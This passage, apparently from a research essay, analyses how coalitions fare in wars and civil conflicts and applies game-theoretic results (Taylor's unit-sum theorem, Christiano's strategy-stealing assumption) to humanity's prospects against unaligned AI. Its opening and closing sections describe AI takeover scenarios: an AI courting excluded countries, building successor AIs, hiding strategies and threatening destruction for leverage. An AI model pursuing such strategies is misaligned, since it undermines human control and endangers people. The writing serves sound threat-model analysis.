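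Suppose each member in the recruitment model gains its own survival and an equal share of this control. Eight of the nine countries would admit the ninth only if control made up less than about 25% of what each member stood to gain at m = 1, 21% at m = 2 and 6% at m = 4. The limit is lowest at m = 4 because the eight would already win 98% of the time. Members therefore have the most reason to exclude others when they feel safest. If they underestimated the AI, they might turn away countries they needed, and the AI could then offer those countries a better position than the coalition had offered.

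The model assumes that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. But for a weakest-link task, such as keeping the AI out of every data centre, the minimum winning coalition would include every country. No country would then be worth excluding, but each could demand a larger share of control in return for taking part.

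## How coalitions fare in interstate wars

Coalitions win battles more often than armies that fight alone. In *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022) examine 492 major battles from 62 interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. A side counts as a battlefield coalition if at least two states or armed groups fought together in the same area. The 228 coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while armies fighting alone won 45%.

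Much of this advantage comes from the United States. In the same data, coalitions without American forces won slightly less often than lone armies, though the difference could be due to chance. These coalitions fielded 50.5% of the soldiers in their battles on average, compared with 58% for coalitions that included Americans. Coalitions with about as many soldiers as their enemies therefore did about as well as lone armies. This suggests that allies lose little strength by fighting together once their troops reach the same battlefield, but the comparison leaves out regiments that governments kept at home and allied armies that arrived too late.

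Daniel Morey, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, studied wars from 1816 to 2007 in *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (2016). He found that coalitions had better odds of victory than states fighting outside a coalition.

### More allies or more division

A coalition may win because its members' combined strength far exceeds the enemy's, even if it wastes much of that strength. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015), Graham, Gartzke and Fariss argue that democracies tend to win their wars because they fight alongside larger and more powerful groups of partners, who bring troops and money and perhaps also legitimacy and confidence. Democracies may also give up less by joining a coalition, because the winners can share what democracies fight for without any of them getting less.

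To measure how much division weakens a side, we need to compare sides that have the same total strength but different numbers of members. *Successful Military Coalitions* (Morey 2018) comes close to this. It treats each side in a war since 1816 as one observation, so a victory by five allies counts once, not five times. It splits the world wars, Korea and Vietnam into separate wars, which gives 188 observations. The analysis controls for which side attacked first, the number of states and the number of democracies on each side, and the ratio of the two sides' scores on a standard index of national power.

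With that ratio held constant, an extra member reduced a side's odds of winning by 37%, which would lower an even chance to 39%. If the extra member was a democracy, an even chance would instead rise to 58%. These results are consistent with those of Graham and colleagues, because a new ally usually brings resources, while Morey's 37% figure applies when the same resources belong to more governments.

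Of the figures in these studies, Morey's comes closest to measuring the harm done by division, but it can't be converted into a value of k. In the same equation, adding one non-democratic member does as much harm as a fall in the power ratio from about 8 to 1 to little more than 1 to 1. An extra ally can't plausibly be that harmful. More likely, the index is a poor measure of the strength that states actually used. It counts everything each member has, as if all these forces were contributed and combined perfectly. Morey also points out that states fighting far from home can often use only part of their military.

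### Who gives the orders

Morey focuses mainly on command. Under independent commands, allies agree on a plan and each army carries out its own part. Under a joint command, a committee of commanders runs the war, or two commanders share authority. Under a unified command, one person can give orders to every ally's forces. States that fight the same enemy without a joint plan don't count as a coalition.

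The table shows a side's chance of victory under each arrangement. The first column of percentages follows from Morey's equation without controls, and the second gives Morey's predictions with controls:

| Command | Without controls | With controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coalition | 42% | 21% |
| Independent | 52% | 33% |
| Joint | 62% | 49% |
| Unified | 71% | 63% |

The overall trend is clearer than the individual steps. The difference between a unified command and no coalition is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). The evidence that unified commands do better than independent ones is weaker (p ≈ 0.09), and none of the differences between neighbouring rows is statistically significant. Morey's equation assumes that all three steps are equally large. Without that assumption, the predictions for independent and joint commands fall and become less certain.

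The predictions with controls also hold the number of states constant, so they don't show how much adding members lowers a coalition's chance of winning. In Morey's equation, a unified command offsets about four extra non-democratic members. Suppose a lone state has an even chance of winning. With the same total strength and a unified command, nine non-democracies would win 16% of the time and nine democracies 99%. A gap this large suggests that the equation is unreliable for coalitions of nine.

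The sample is small too. Morey lists 30 coalitions, of which 17 had unified commands, 10 joint commands and only three independent ones. The three were the Balkan states that beat the Ottoman Empire in 1912–13 and the Arab coalitions that fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Anything else that weakened the Arab armies can therefore look like an effect of independent command. Some classifications are also debatable. Morey writes that the coalition in the Boxer Rebellion created a committee of all its members, but lists its command as unified.

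A single commander can decide faster than a committee and can limit how far members pursue their own aims. During the Second World War, Churchill wanted to invade the Balkans, partly to keep the Soviet Union out. Eisenhower, as supreme commander, refused to release landing craft from the invasion of France, which did much to end the argument. Morey adds that American ownership of the landing craft also helped.

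Governments keep a good deal of control even under a unified command. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the American general Wesley Clark commanded NATO's forces, but several governments would not let their pilots attack targets in cities. A unified command also can't make up for a side's other weaknesses. Austria and its German allies had one in 1866 and lost to Prussia within weeks. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 won easily, although it divided command between an American and a Saudi general.

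*Centralized command and coalition victory* (Morey 2020) again finds that the odds of victory rise as members give up more control. *Organizing for performance* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer 2020) argues instead that a command structure has to suit the size of each partner's contribution, so that it uses the forces efficiently and discourages free-riding. It supports this with evidence from British and French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second.

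In *How Friends Fight*, Mahoney (2023) uses data on command arrangements on each front from 1900 to 2003. Multinational command institutions improved strategic performance when members had similar bargaining power but hampered it in other coalitions. Mahoney studies whether coalitions achieve their political aims, which is not the same as winning, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that more central control always helps.

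A dominant member could also explain part of Morey's result. Members may more easily accept a single commander when one ally supplies most of the troops, and a dominant ally has less reason to free-ride. The coalition might then win because of that ally's strength and effort, with the unified command contributing little.

### The single commander of 1918

In August 1914 Britain sent a small army to France under Sir John French. The war minister, Lord Kitchener, ordered him to minimize losses and wrote that "your command is entirely an independent one". The French commander, Joseph Joffre, believed he had authority over all the Allied troops. According to Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, their dispute over where the British would fight delayed the counter-offensive on the Marne and gave the Germans more time to prepare. Sir John French followed Joffre's direction during the battle, then insisted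 on full control again.

For most of the next three years, the two armies cooperated by negotiation. In 1917 the British government put its army under a French general, Robert Nivelle, for one offensive. The offensive failed, which made British commanders more reluctant to accept French command again.

Germany attacked on 21 March 1918, hoping to win before American troops arrived in large numbers. The main attack hit the British near where their line met the French one. Each army had its own reserves. The French commander, Philippe Pétain, cared most about protecting Paris, while the British commander, Douglas Haig, also had to protect the Channel ports that supplied his army. If the two armies had retreated in different directions, the Germans could have gone through the gap and fought them one at a time.

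On 26 March, at Doullens, the British and French governments gave the French general Ferdinand Foch the task of coordinating their armies. On 3 April, with American agreement, they gave him strategic direction of operations on the Western Front. But each national commander kept tactical control and could appeal to his own government if he thought an order endangered his army.

The main change was that one person, Foch, could now decide where to send reserves. He sent French divisions north to support the British. In July, British divisions moved to the Marne, although Haig expected another attack in Flanders. From August, Foch coordinated a series of Allied attacks along the front, and Germany signed an armistice in November.

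The British and French also disagreed with John Pershing, the American commander, about how to use his troops. They wanted to put each new American division wherever the line was weakest, while he wanted to wait until he had enough divisions to hold a sector of his own. Scattered divisions would have served under foreign generals, which he feared would damage morale and give others the credit for what the Americans did. Pershing agreed to lend divisions because of the German offensive, but only after the Allies assured him that the divisions would return to American command as soon as possible.

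It is hard to tell how much the single commander contributed to victory, because the number of American troops in France also rose from about 300,000 in March to nearly 2 million in November, and the German army had lost hundreds of thousands of men in its offensives. Foch's role probably mattered most in the spring, when the Allies were short of reserves and keeping them in the wrong place was most dangerous.

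The governments accepted even this limited authority only because they faced the prospect of defeat. Morey thinks states usually surrender control over their forces only when they have no other choice. An enemy that can win quickly may therefore never face the coalition at its most united.

The case also shows why Morey's statistics make unified command look more effective than it is. Morey classifies each coalition by the most unified command it had at any point in the war, so the Western Allies count as unified throughout, although they had no supreme commander for about 44 of the war's 51 months. A coalition that collapses early never gets the chance to unify, so its defeat counts against a weaker form of command.

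### Experience, language and trust

In the battle data, coalitions won nearly 60% of their battles if at least two members had recently fought together, and 40% if none had. Coalitions without this experience did worse than armies fighting alone. Experience seemed to help both outnumbered coalitions and those that outnumbered the enemy. It made no difference to coalitions with American forces or those made up only of democracies.

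Cappella Zielinski and Grauer think inexperienced partners struggle partly because they are still competing over command, as Joffre and French did. But their comparison doesn't control for other differences between the groups. They also count partners as experienced after one major battle together in the same war. A coalition that breaks up after losing its first battle therefore adds a defeat to the inexperienced group and never enters the experienced one, which may explain some of the 20-point gap.

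The evidence on language and equipment comes from individual cases. Morey describes how a shortage of bilingual officers slowed liaison between the British and French in the First World War, while German and Austrian forces benefited from sharing a language. In 1866, cavalry from Hesse-Cassel, one of Austria's allies, came under fire from their own side when returning from patrols because their uniforms looked like Prussian ones.

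Distrust can stop allies from fighting side by side. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union, it had to keep its Romanian and Hungarian allies apart. A Hungarian commander once threatened to turn his troops against a Romanian unit that had moved in behind them. Both countries still accepted German leadership, so Morey suggests that a coalition can work if every member trusts the coalition's leader, even if the members don't trust each other.

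Allies often have good reason to be wary of each other. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. This parallels the laboratory finding that victory does little to make allies gentler with each other.

### Why win rates can mislead

States choose which wars to join. Suppose they join only sides that already have a 70% chance of winning, and then contribute nothing. Coalitions will win 70% of their wars even though the extra members are useless. Now suppose instead states look for allies only when they face a very strong enemy, and allies raise their chance of winning from 20% to 45%. Coalitions will lose 55% of their wars even though allies more than double their chances of winning.

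Both kinds of selection probably affect the real figures, and their effects run in opposite directions. A 54% win rate is therefore compatible with allies helping a great deal or hardly at all.

Successful threats are also missing from the data. An enemy facing an overwhelming coalition may give in without a fight, so the coalitions that go to war tend to be those whose enemies thought they had a chance. But a larger coalition does not always deter better. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners defending the status quo. In the model, free-riding or doubts about who is willing to fight can weaken deterrence, and whether extra members help depends on how dominant the great power is.

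Researchers can try to correct for selection by finding something that affects whether a coalition forms but has no separate effect on the result. Chiba and Johnson (2019) extended this method to study how long 255 crises after the Second World War lasted, because they expected the same factors to influence both the length of a crisis and the formation of a coalition. Morey (2016) reported that coalitions kept their advantage after corrections for selection and related problems. Such corrections are difficult because most things that attract allies, such as location or wealth, can also affect who wins.

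Even with a perfect correction, we would learn only whether a state does better with allies than without them. To find k, we would have to compare a coalition with the same forces under a single government, and few historical cases allow that.

### What the record implies for k

None of these studies estimates k. The closest is *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), in which Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay fit a model of bargaining and war to data on international disputes. They allow for free-riding and competition between partners, so a coalition's power isn't simply the sum of its members' power. They can then simulate disputes with different participants. For example, they test whether the two world wars would have gone very differently if the United States had joined sooner and its allies had done less as a result.

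An early version shows how much such an estimate depends on its assumptions. *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay 2016) used 2,295 disputes from 1816 to 2001 and a lottery rule that weighted each state's effort by its military effectiveness. The data included whether a dispute led to war and who won, but not how much effort each ally made. Kenkel and Ramsay therefore inferred effort levels from the model's equations, without checking them directly against what allies had done.

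Morey's predictions allow a rough calculation of a different kind. Suppose that a unified command has a k of 1, and that the whole difference between command types comes from coordination. Under the ratio form, a side's odds of winning equal its lead in effort raised to the power m, so the predicted odds give these values of k:

| Decisiveness m | Independent commands | Joint command |
| --- | --- | --- |
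| 1 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Statistical error widens the range further. For independent commands, the 95% confidence interval in Morey's equation runs from 0.09 to 0.75 at m = 1 and from 0.55 to 0.93 at m = 4. The square-root penalty for nine separate armies, 0.33, is well within the m = 1 interval but below the m = 4 interval.

These values may be too high or too low. A coalition with a unified command still depends on governments that decide how many troops to send, so its true k is probably below 1. If so, all the values in the table should be lower. But if Morey's method exaggerates the benefit of unified command, the values for the other two types should be higher. With so few coalitions and no reliable value of m, the record of interstate wars is compatible with any k from about 0.3 to 0.9 and gives little reason to prefer one part of that range.

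## What splits do to rebel movements

Only three of Morey's 30 interstate coalitions fought under independent commands. Civil wars provide many more cases of a fairly unified side facing a divided one, because rebels often lack a common command and governments usually have one. *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour 2012) cites a count in which combatants splintered in almost half of all civil wars since 1989.

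They treat all the organisations that claim to act for the same people or cause as one movement. A movement is more fragmented when it has a larger number of independent organisations, the institutions linking them are weaker, and power is spread more evenly among them.

The number of groups in a movement, their relative strength and the institutions linking them can all change during a war. In the 1970s, defections from the Eritrean Liberation Front left several evenly matched groups fighting Ethiopia with no institutions to link them. Two of them merged into a new front, which fought the old one, pushed it out of Eritrea by the early 1980s and absorbed its remnants, uniting the movement.

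### Competing with other rebels

In a split movement, each organisation competes with the others for private advantage while fighting for the common cause, as in Münster's model of simultaneous conflicts. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, counted the factions in self-determination movements from 1960 to 2008. Movements with more factions had more violence against the state, more fighting between factions and more attacks by factions on civilians of their own ethnic group. Existing factions also became more violent when a new one appeared.

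This pattern looks like the excessive effort in a coalition that divides the prize according to each member's effort. Free-riding alone would not produce it. But more violence against the state does not necessarily bring victory closer, since some groups use violence to wreck a deal that would benefit a rival.

Armed groups also change sides. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia argues that they seek minimum winning coalitions, much as in Riker's theory, and switch when the balance of strength changes. In Afghanistan, Abdul Rashid Dostum helped Ahmad Shah Massoud take Kabul in 1992, attacked him in 1994 and joined him again after the Taliban captured the city in 1996.

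### Why wars with more parties last longer

A veto player is an actor that can keep a war going if it rejects a settlement. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, David Cunningham (2006) argues that extra veto players lengthen civil wars because fewer agreements satisfy everyone, the parties find it harder to judge each other's strength, and each has a reason to hold out for better terms. For example, if each rebel group independently has a 70% chance of accepting a government's offer, the chance that three groups all accept is only 34%.

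Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* analyses more than 200 wars since the Second World War. According to one of its chapters, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2011), a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as a war with two. Wars with more veto players also kill more people and are followed by shorter periods of peace.

Cunningham compares Rwanda, where two combatants negotiated early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where talks began only after years of war and took another decade to bring in every significant rebel group. Quick settlements do not always last, however, and the Rwandan agreement did not prevent the genocide of 1994.

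Splits did not always prolong the wars simulated in Findley and Rudloff's *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012), and wars with splits often ended in negotiated agreements. In the model, combatants learn about each other's strength by fighting and bargaining, and may break apart. Settlements came faster under rules that required fewer combatants to agree, so the number of groups may matter less than how many of them can block a deal. These results come from a computer model, whereas Cunningham's come from actual wars. A later study by the same researchers, *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence* (2016), linked splintering during a war to a shorter peace afterwards.

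A longer war is not always worse for the rebels. A weak movement may survive because it has no single leader for the government to defeat or buy off, and if it survives, it may eventually win concessions.

### One dominant group

In *The Structure of Success*, Krause (2014) studies success directly by comparing 17 campaigns from the Palestinian and Algerian national movements. Krause counts a group as significant if its membership, wealth or number of seats in shared institutions is at least a third of the strongest group's. A movement with only one significant group is hegemonic. A movement with more than one is united if they all belong to one alliance and fragmented if they do not. Krause grades each campaign on a four-step scale from no gains to a new state.

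Hegemonic movements were more likely to succeed than united or fragmented ones, and united movements were more similar to fragmented ones than to hegemonic ones. Krause's explanation is that a weaker group has little to gain from a victory that puts its rival in charge of the new state, so it may prefer to sabotage negotiations and wait until it is stronger. A dominant group has no serious rival and can expect to govern if the movement wins.

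The models of free-riding support the same conclusion for a different reason. The nine countries wasted less of their strength when one of them held 50 of the 90 units. That coalition would count as hegemonic under Krause's one-third rule. Dominance can therefore substitute for agreement among equals by both increasing effort and reducing rivalry.

Krause's evidence is weaker on whether a good alliance could do as well as a hegemonic movement. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-16* (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues, 2018) discusses Krause's later book, which adds the Irish and Zionist movements. By Krause's definition, neither of these was ever united, the Palestinians were united only in 1974, and the Algerians were united only in 1944–45 and 1951. An alliance that works well enough to merge into one organisation may then count as hegemonic, which would remove some of the best alliances from the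 comparison.

Other researchers see advantages in division. Krause quotes Kathleen Cunningham's 2011 conclusion that "internally divided movements are more likely to get concessions from their host states". A government may make concessions to moderates to draw them away from radicals, whose presence makes the moderates look like better partners. Cunningham's conclusion is compatible with Krause's finding if division brings small gains more often but full independence less often. Concessions to one faction can also weaken the side that receives them, like the separate deals described earlier. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Cunningham 2013) also finds that divided movements are much more likely to end up in a civil war.

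Krause's article opened with the common advice that Syria's rebels had to unite to defeat Bashar al-Assad. They never fully united, but by the time his government fell in 2024, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the offensive, had defeated or absorbed most of its rivals in the north-west. That fits Krause's theory, although the weakness of Assad's army and foreign backers also mattered.

Krause argues that hegemonic movements, which are dominated by one group, are less likely to produce stable democracies after victory, and Bakke gives Algeria as an example. The weaker members of a coalition may therefore resist dominance by one group, even though it gives the coalition the best chance of winning.

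### A network of allies and enemies in Congo

Counting groups or ranking them by size leaves out who is fighting whom. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) builds a contest model around these relationships and applies it to the Second Congo War. When the war began in 1998, Rwanda and Uganda were both fighting President Laurent Kabila. By 1999 their armies were fighting each other in Kisangani, and the rebel movement they had backed had split into one faction backed by Rwanda and another backed by Uganda.

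In the model, groups choose their own effort and compete for shares of a prize. What counts is each group's operational performance:

performance = own effort + β × allies' effort − γ × enemies' effort

A group's share of the prize is its performance divided by the total performance of all groups. Suppose three equal groups compete for a prize of 100, each unit of effort costs one unit, and β and γ are both 0.2. The model then gives different results depending on how the first two groups are related:

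| First two groups | Effort of each | Third group's effort | Share of each of the first two | Each of the first two gains | Third group gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33% | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Allies | 16.3 | 23.4 | 31% | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| Enemies | 31.9 | 20.4 | 36% | 3.8 | 8.2 |

Allies fight less because each benefits from the other's effort, while enemies fight more because each side's effort also damages the other's performance. König and colleagues write that having more allies increases a group's share of the prize, but their equations imply the opposite. In this example, allies get a smaller share and are better off only because they put in less effort.

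König and colleagues estimated β and γ using 4,676 violent events involving 80 armed groups between 1998 and 2010. A simple correlation would be misleading because allies react to each other and the same event may affect several groups at once, so the study used rainfall. In wet years, farm work pays better and roads turn to mud, so armed groups in the area find it harder to recruit and move. Rain where an ally operates therefore changes how much the ally fights, which lets the researchers measure how the group responds. After adjusting for rain in the group's own area, the method assumes that rain in the ally's area affects the group only through the ally's fighting.

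They found that a group takes part in about 8 more clashes a year when its enemies take part in 100 more, and about 11 fewer when its allies take part in 100 more. Fighting by neutral groups had no clear effect. The response to allies is less certain, because it did not hold up when they identified alliances from the years up to 2002 and tested the model on later years, perhaps because some alliances had changed.

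The average group had 2.4 allies and about 3 enemies. If it took part in 100 more clashes, its allies together would take part in about 27 fewer and its enemies in about 24 more, before any further reactions. Free-riding would cancel about a quarter of the extra effort, compared with all of it in the simplest model of a public prize. But k was not necessarily about three quarters, because the estimate for allies also reflects how much their fighting helps. In the model, it implies that an ally's clash is worth only about a ninth of a group's own, which leaves allies little to free-ride on.

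König and colleagues also simulated changes to the network. If every pair of enemies became neutral, total fighting would fall by 65%. Those pairs include rebels and governments, so this scenario is closer to a general peace than to a united rebellion. Clashes between the Rwandan and Congolese armies made up only about 1% of the violence, but ending their enmity would reduce total fighting by 6%.

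In simulations, making it ten times as costly for a single group to fight would typically reduce its effort by 40–60%, but other groups would fight more, and total fighting would fall by at most 3%. Removing all the foreign groups would reduce total fighting by 27% if other relationships stayed the same, and by 41% if the remaining groups could change allies and enemies. The simulations don't predict who would win.

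### Splits as a result of losing

Movements may split because they are losing. Defeats give members reasons to blame their leaders, surrender separately or look for another sponsor. Comparing united and divided movements can therefore overstate the harm of division.

Governments also cause splits. *One for All* (2023) studies armed groups that fought their governments between 1946 and 2008 and finds that massive state violence against a group's civilian supporters makes the group more likely to break apart. Governments can back a rival organisation too, as South Africa's security services did when they supported the Inkatha Freedom Party against the African National Congress.

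Peace talks may also split a movement, because some members accept an offer that others reject. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) cite an earlier study in which international mediation made rebel splits more likely. But governments cannot always divide a movement at will. According to a review of Krause's book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, no government in Krause's cases created enough fragmentation on its own to doom the movement it faced.

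Success can also produce dominance. In Kosovo, the pacifist Democratic League led the Albanian movement until the Kosovo Liberation Army, initially a small group of militants, began an insurgency in 1997. Popular support moved to the militants within a year. Their dominance grew when they gained access to weapons from Albania and NATO intervened in 1999. After the war, the militants split into rival parties. In a study that recorded only their dominance and the movement's success, the effect of outside help could look like an effect of dominance.

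### Which lessons apply to a larger coalition

Governments are usually stronger than the rebels they fight, so divided movements would often lose even if they united. Adria Lawrence, a reviewer in the roundtable, doubts that the Palestinians would have gained a state under one dominant group. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) argues that strong rebels tend to fight short wars and win concessions, while weak ones can survive for years in remote areas without being able to force a deal.

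This makes it hard to estimate k from how often rebels win. Suppose division wastes half of a side's strength and m is 4. Division then lowers the chance of winning from 99% to 84% for a side with a threefold lead, and from 1.2% to less than 0.1% for a side outnumbered three to one. The odds fall by the same factor in both cases, but a sample of a few dozen outnumbered movements would probably include no victories, whether the movements were united or divided.

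The motives behind rebel splits are more likely to apply to larger coalitions than the benefits of scattering are. A larger coalition can also contain members who fear being ruled by their partners after victory, and a unified enemy can offer them separate deals. A dominant member may reduce these problems if the others accept its leadership. Scattered rebels can gain by hiding and outlasting a government that tires of the war, but a coalition that must stop an enemy quickly cannot win that way.

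A common threat may also unite people too late. In occupied Poland, pre-war politics had divided Jewish organisations into rival camps. They came together to resist in late 1942, after the Germans had deported most of the community, and fought side by side in the Warsaw Ghetto uprising the following spring.

The war over Nagorno-Karabakh is a closer parallel to the nine countries because the more divided side had more people. When fighting began in 1988, as many as fifty paramilitary groups fought on the Armenian side. In 1992 a State Defense Committee began merging them into a single army, which worked closely with the forces of newly independent Armenia. Azerbaijan had about twice Armenia's population, but its governments never brought their own competing militias under control, and many of the businessmen who raised those militias cared more about power in the capital than about the war.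 The Armenians had won by the 1994 ceasefire. Bakke and colleagues give Armenian institutions much of the credit, but one war is not enough evidence to separate the effect of those institutions from differences in leadership, training and outside support.

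## Whether a divided majority can copy a unified minority

Azerbaijan had about twice Armenia's population, so in principle it could have raised two armies, each as large and well organised as Armenia's, without putting them under a common command. Any side that outnumbers its opponent can similarly split into groups the size of the opponent and have each group do what the opponent does. In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved that in some games this is enough to give a majority its proportional share. A well-known argument about humanity's prospects against unaligned AI starts from that proof.

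### Splitting into blocs

In what Taylor calls a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and everyone's actions together determine each player's share of a fixed total. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. They may also depend on a fact that nobody knows in advance, such as which of several technologies will work. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares. Members of a coalition can choose their actions together, for example by rolling a die that only they can see.

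Suppose 90 of 100 players face a coalition of 10, and the 90 split into nine blocs of 10. The coalition's policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members might take. Each bloc copies this policy, drawing its members' actions independently of the other blocs. All ten groups now choose in the same way, and the game is symmetric, so each group expects the same share. The shares add up to 1, so the coalition expects a tenth and the majority expects nine tenths.

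Any leftover members of the majority can do anything. The opponent still expects no more than each bloc does, so its expected share is at most a tenth. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the shares. For example, a coalition with 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, because every bloc makes the same bet on it as the opponent.

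The majority needs unity only within blocs as large as its opponent, and the blocs never have to talk to each other. The nine countries could form three alliances of three, each with 30 units, the same as the tenth country. Taylor adds that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. The proof allows for this, because each bloc has to keep secrets among only as many people as the opponent does.

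Unity within a bloc is still hard to achieve. According to *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of university lecture notes, a team effectively becomes a single player if its members can communicate freely and privately during play. Few alliances of three governments can communicate nearly that freely and privately.

The blocs don't free-ride on each other because each keeps whatever it wins. Free-riding disappeared in much the same way when members shared a private prize in proportion to effort. If the blocs instead all needed the opponent defeated, each would again prefer to leave that to the others.

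### What wider unity adds

The theorem gives a minimum, and a fully united majority can sometimes do much better. Taylor also describes a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who picked the most popular one split everything. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers and 67 players face 33. If the 67 secretly agree on a random number, the 33 have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and the majority expects more than 99.9% of the shares. If the majority instead splits into two blocs that copy the 33, it is guaranteed only two thirds. With 99 players against one, uniting the whole majority would add less than a percentage point.

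*Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric zero-sum games, where one side's gains equal the other's losses, played by one player against an alliance of all the others. The allies can always at least break even without coordinating their random choices. In one three-player game, each player shows "one" or "two", and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Two allies who secretly toss a coin and both show the result together gain 1 on average. If they choose independently, they can't guarantee more than breaking even.

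In another version, each of the two players who match pays 1 to the one who differs. The allies gain 1 between them if they agree beforehand that one will always show "one" and the other "two", so they don't need to communicate secretly during the game.

*Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2024) models allies who each spread a budget over several battlefields against the same adversary. It finds that, in almost every case, some exchange of battlefields and budgets before the fighting leaves each ally better off. A majority of separate blocs could therefore capture some of the benefits of unity through a single deal, without a common command.

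The allies in Buck and colleagues' games can break even without knowing the opponent's strategy, by all playing the strategy that would be an equilibrium if everyone used it. The same reasoning works for blocs of equal size. But finding that strategy requires knowing how actions determine payoffs. Taylor's blocs don't need to know this, but they do need to know what the opponent is doing.

### A majority that loses

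A majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game, although one reader who commented on Taylor's post took the theorem to mean that it never can.

Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more common colour pays 1, and those who chose the less common colour split the money equally. Two players form a coalition in which one always chooses red and the other always chooses blue. The other three players are the majority. If all three choose blue, four players pay 1 each and the pair's red player collects 4, so the pair gains 3. If two of them choose blue and one chooses red, three players pay and the two reds get 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the majority loses 0.5. The other possibilities are the same with the colours reversed, so the majority always loses.

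Two of the three majority players can copy the minority pair by choosing different colours, and they then do exactly as well as that pair. The third has no partner, and both pairs gain at that player's expense. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum game in which the majority, with 60% of the players, gets 50% of the shares.

The same kind of game shows that Taylor's theorem cannot be improved. If the majority contains q complete blocs the size of the opponent, the most it can be sure of is q/(q + 1) of the shares:

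| Majority and minority, out of 100 players | Complete blocs | Share the majority can be sure of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 50% |
| 66 and 34 | 1 | 50% |
| 70 and 30 | 2 | 67% |
| 97 and 3 | 32 | 97% |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 99% |

The three players in the colour game would lose even if they had one commander and saw the pair's choices first, so disunity does not cause these losses. They lose because the rules penalise surplus members. This penalty matters a good deal to a side with a narrow majority but hardly at all to one with a 99% majority.

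### The strategy-stealing assumption

paulfchristiano, the username of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, applies Taylor's theorem to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. If humans split into 99 groups that each gain influence as effectively as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The strategy-stealing assumption is that each group has such a strategy available. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

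Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true but still a useful starting point, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first, which Christiano considers the most important, is that people may be able to build powerful AI but not make it pursue their goals. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can then gain influence by building a smarter AI with the same aim, and people who want something else can't copy this strategy.

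Several of the other failures correspond to assumptions in contest models. Taylor's symmetry resembles the axiom that only effort counts, not who makes it. A defender's advantage violates this axiom, and so does a surprise attack, because its victims have no time to respond in kind. Taylor acknowledges that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. The blocs would therefore have to copy how the opponent makes a plan from its circumstances, and it isn't clear how they could.

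In the comments on the strategy-stealing post, Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, objected that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term strategy that humans' AIs couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that those AIs wouldn't have to watch and imitate it, because they would use whatever procedure it used to find its strategy. Dai was not convinced and later compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A human player can see that the AI is taking better positions, but can match it only by handing every decision to another AI that plays to win. Christiano's reply therefore works only if an AI under human control can use the procedure as well as the unaligned AI can.

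The size of the blocs matters when a contest favours larger actors. Suppose the nine countries and the tenth commit all their resources, every independent actor fights every other, and the ratio form gives each one's chance of winning. The tenth country then wins this often:

| How the nine are organised | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine separate countries | 25% | 50% | 90% |
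| Three blocs of three | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One bloc of nine | 25% | 10% | 1% |

Under the lottery rule, division makes no difference. When m is higher, blocs that match the tenth country still hold it to a quarter, but countries that fight alone do much worse. Copying the minority therefore protects the majority against growing returns to size only if the majority can form blocs of the right size.

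Taylor's players also compete for a fixed total, but fighting usually uses up some of the prize. In Hirshleifer's model with m at 1, the nine countries under one commander take 30 of the 60 units of output. If they split into three blocs, each the size of the tenth country, all four actors behave identically and the blocs' combined share rises from half to three quarters. But each actor now puts 22.5 of its 30 units of resources into fighting, which leaves only 30 units of output. The blocs together get 22.5 of these, less than the 30 they took under one commander.

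Threats are a more serious problem. In Christiano's example, the 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything, and the 99% can't make a comparable threat. In *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, Lukas Finnveden says the argument fails here because it assumes a zero-sum game. Finnveden adds that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, although they benefit as much as anyone. A minority could therefore gain by leaving a large united group to provide these goods. If the majority split into small blocs that all copied this strategy, nobody would provide them.

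### Whether humans could form the blocs

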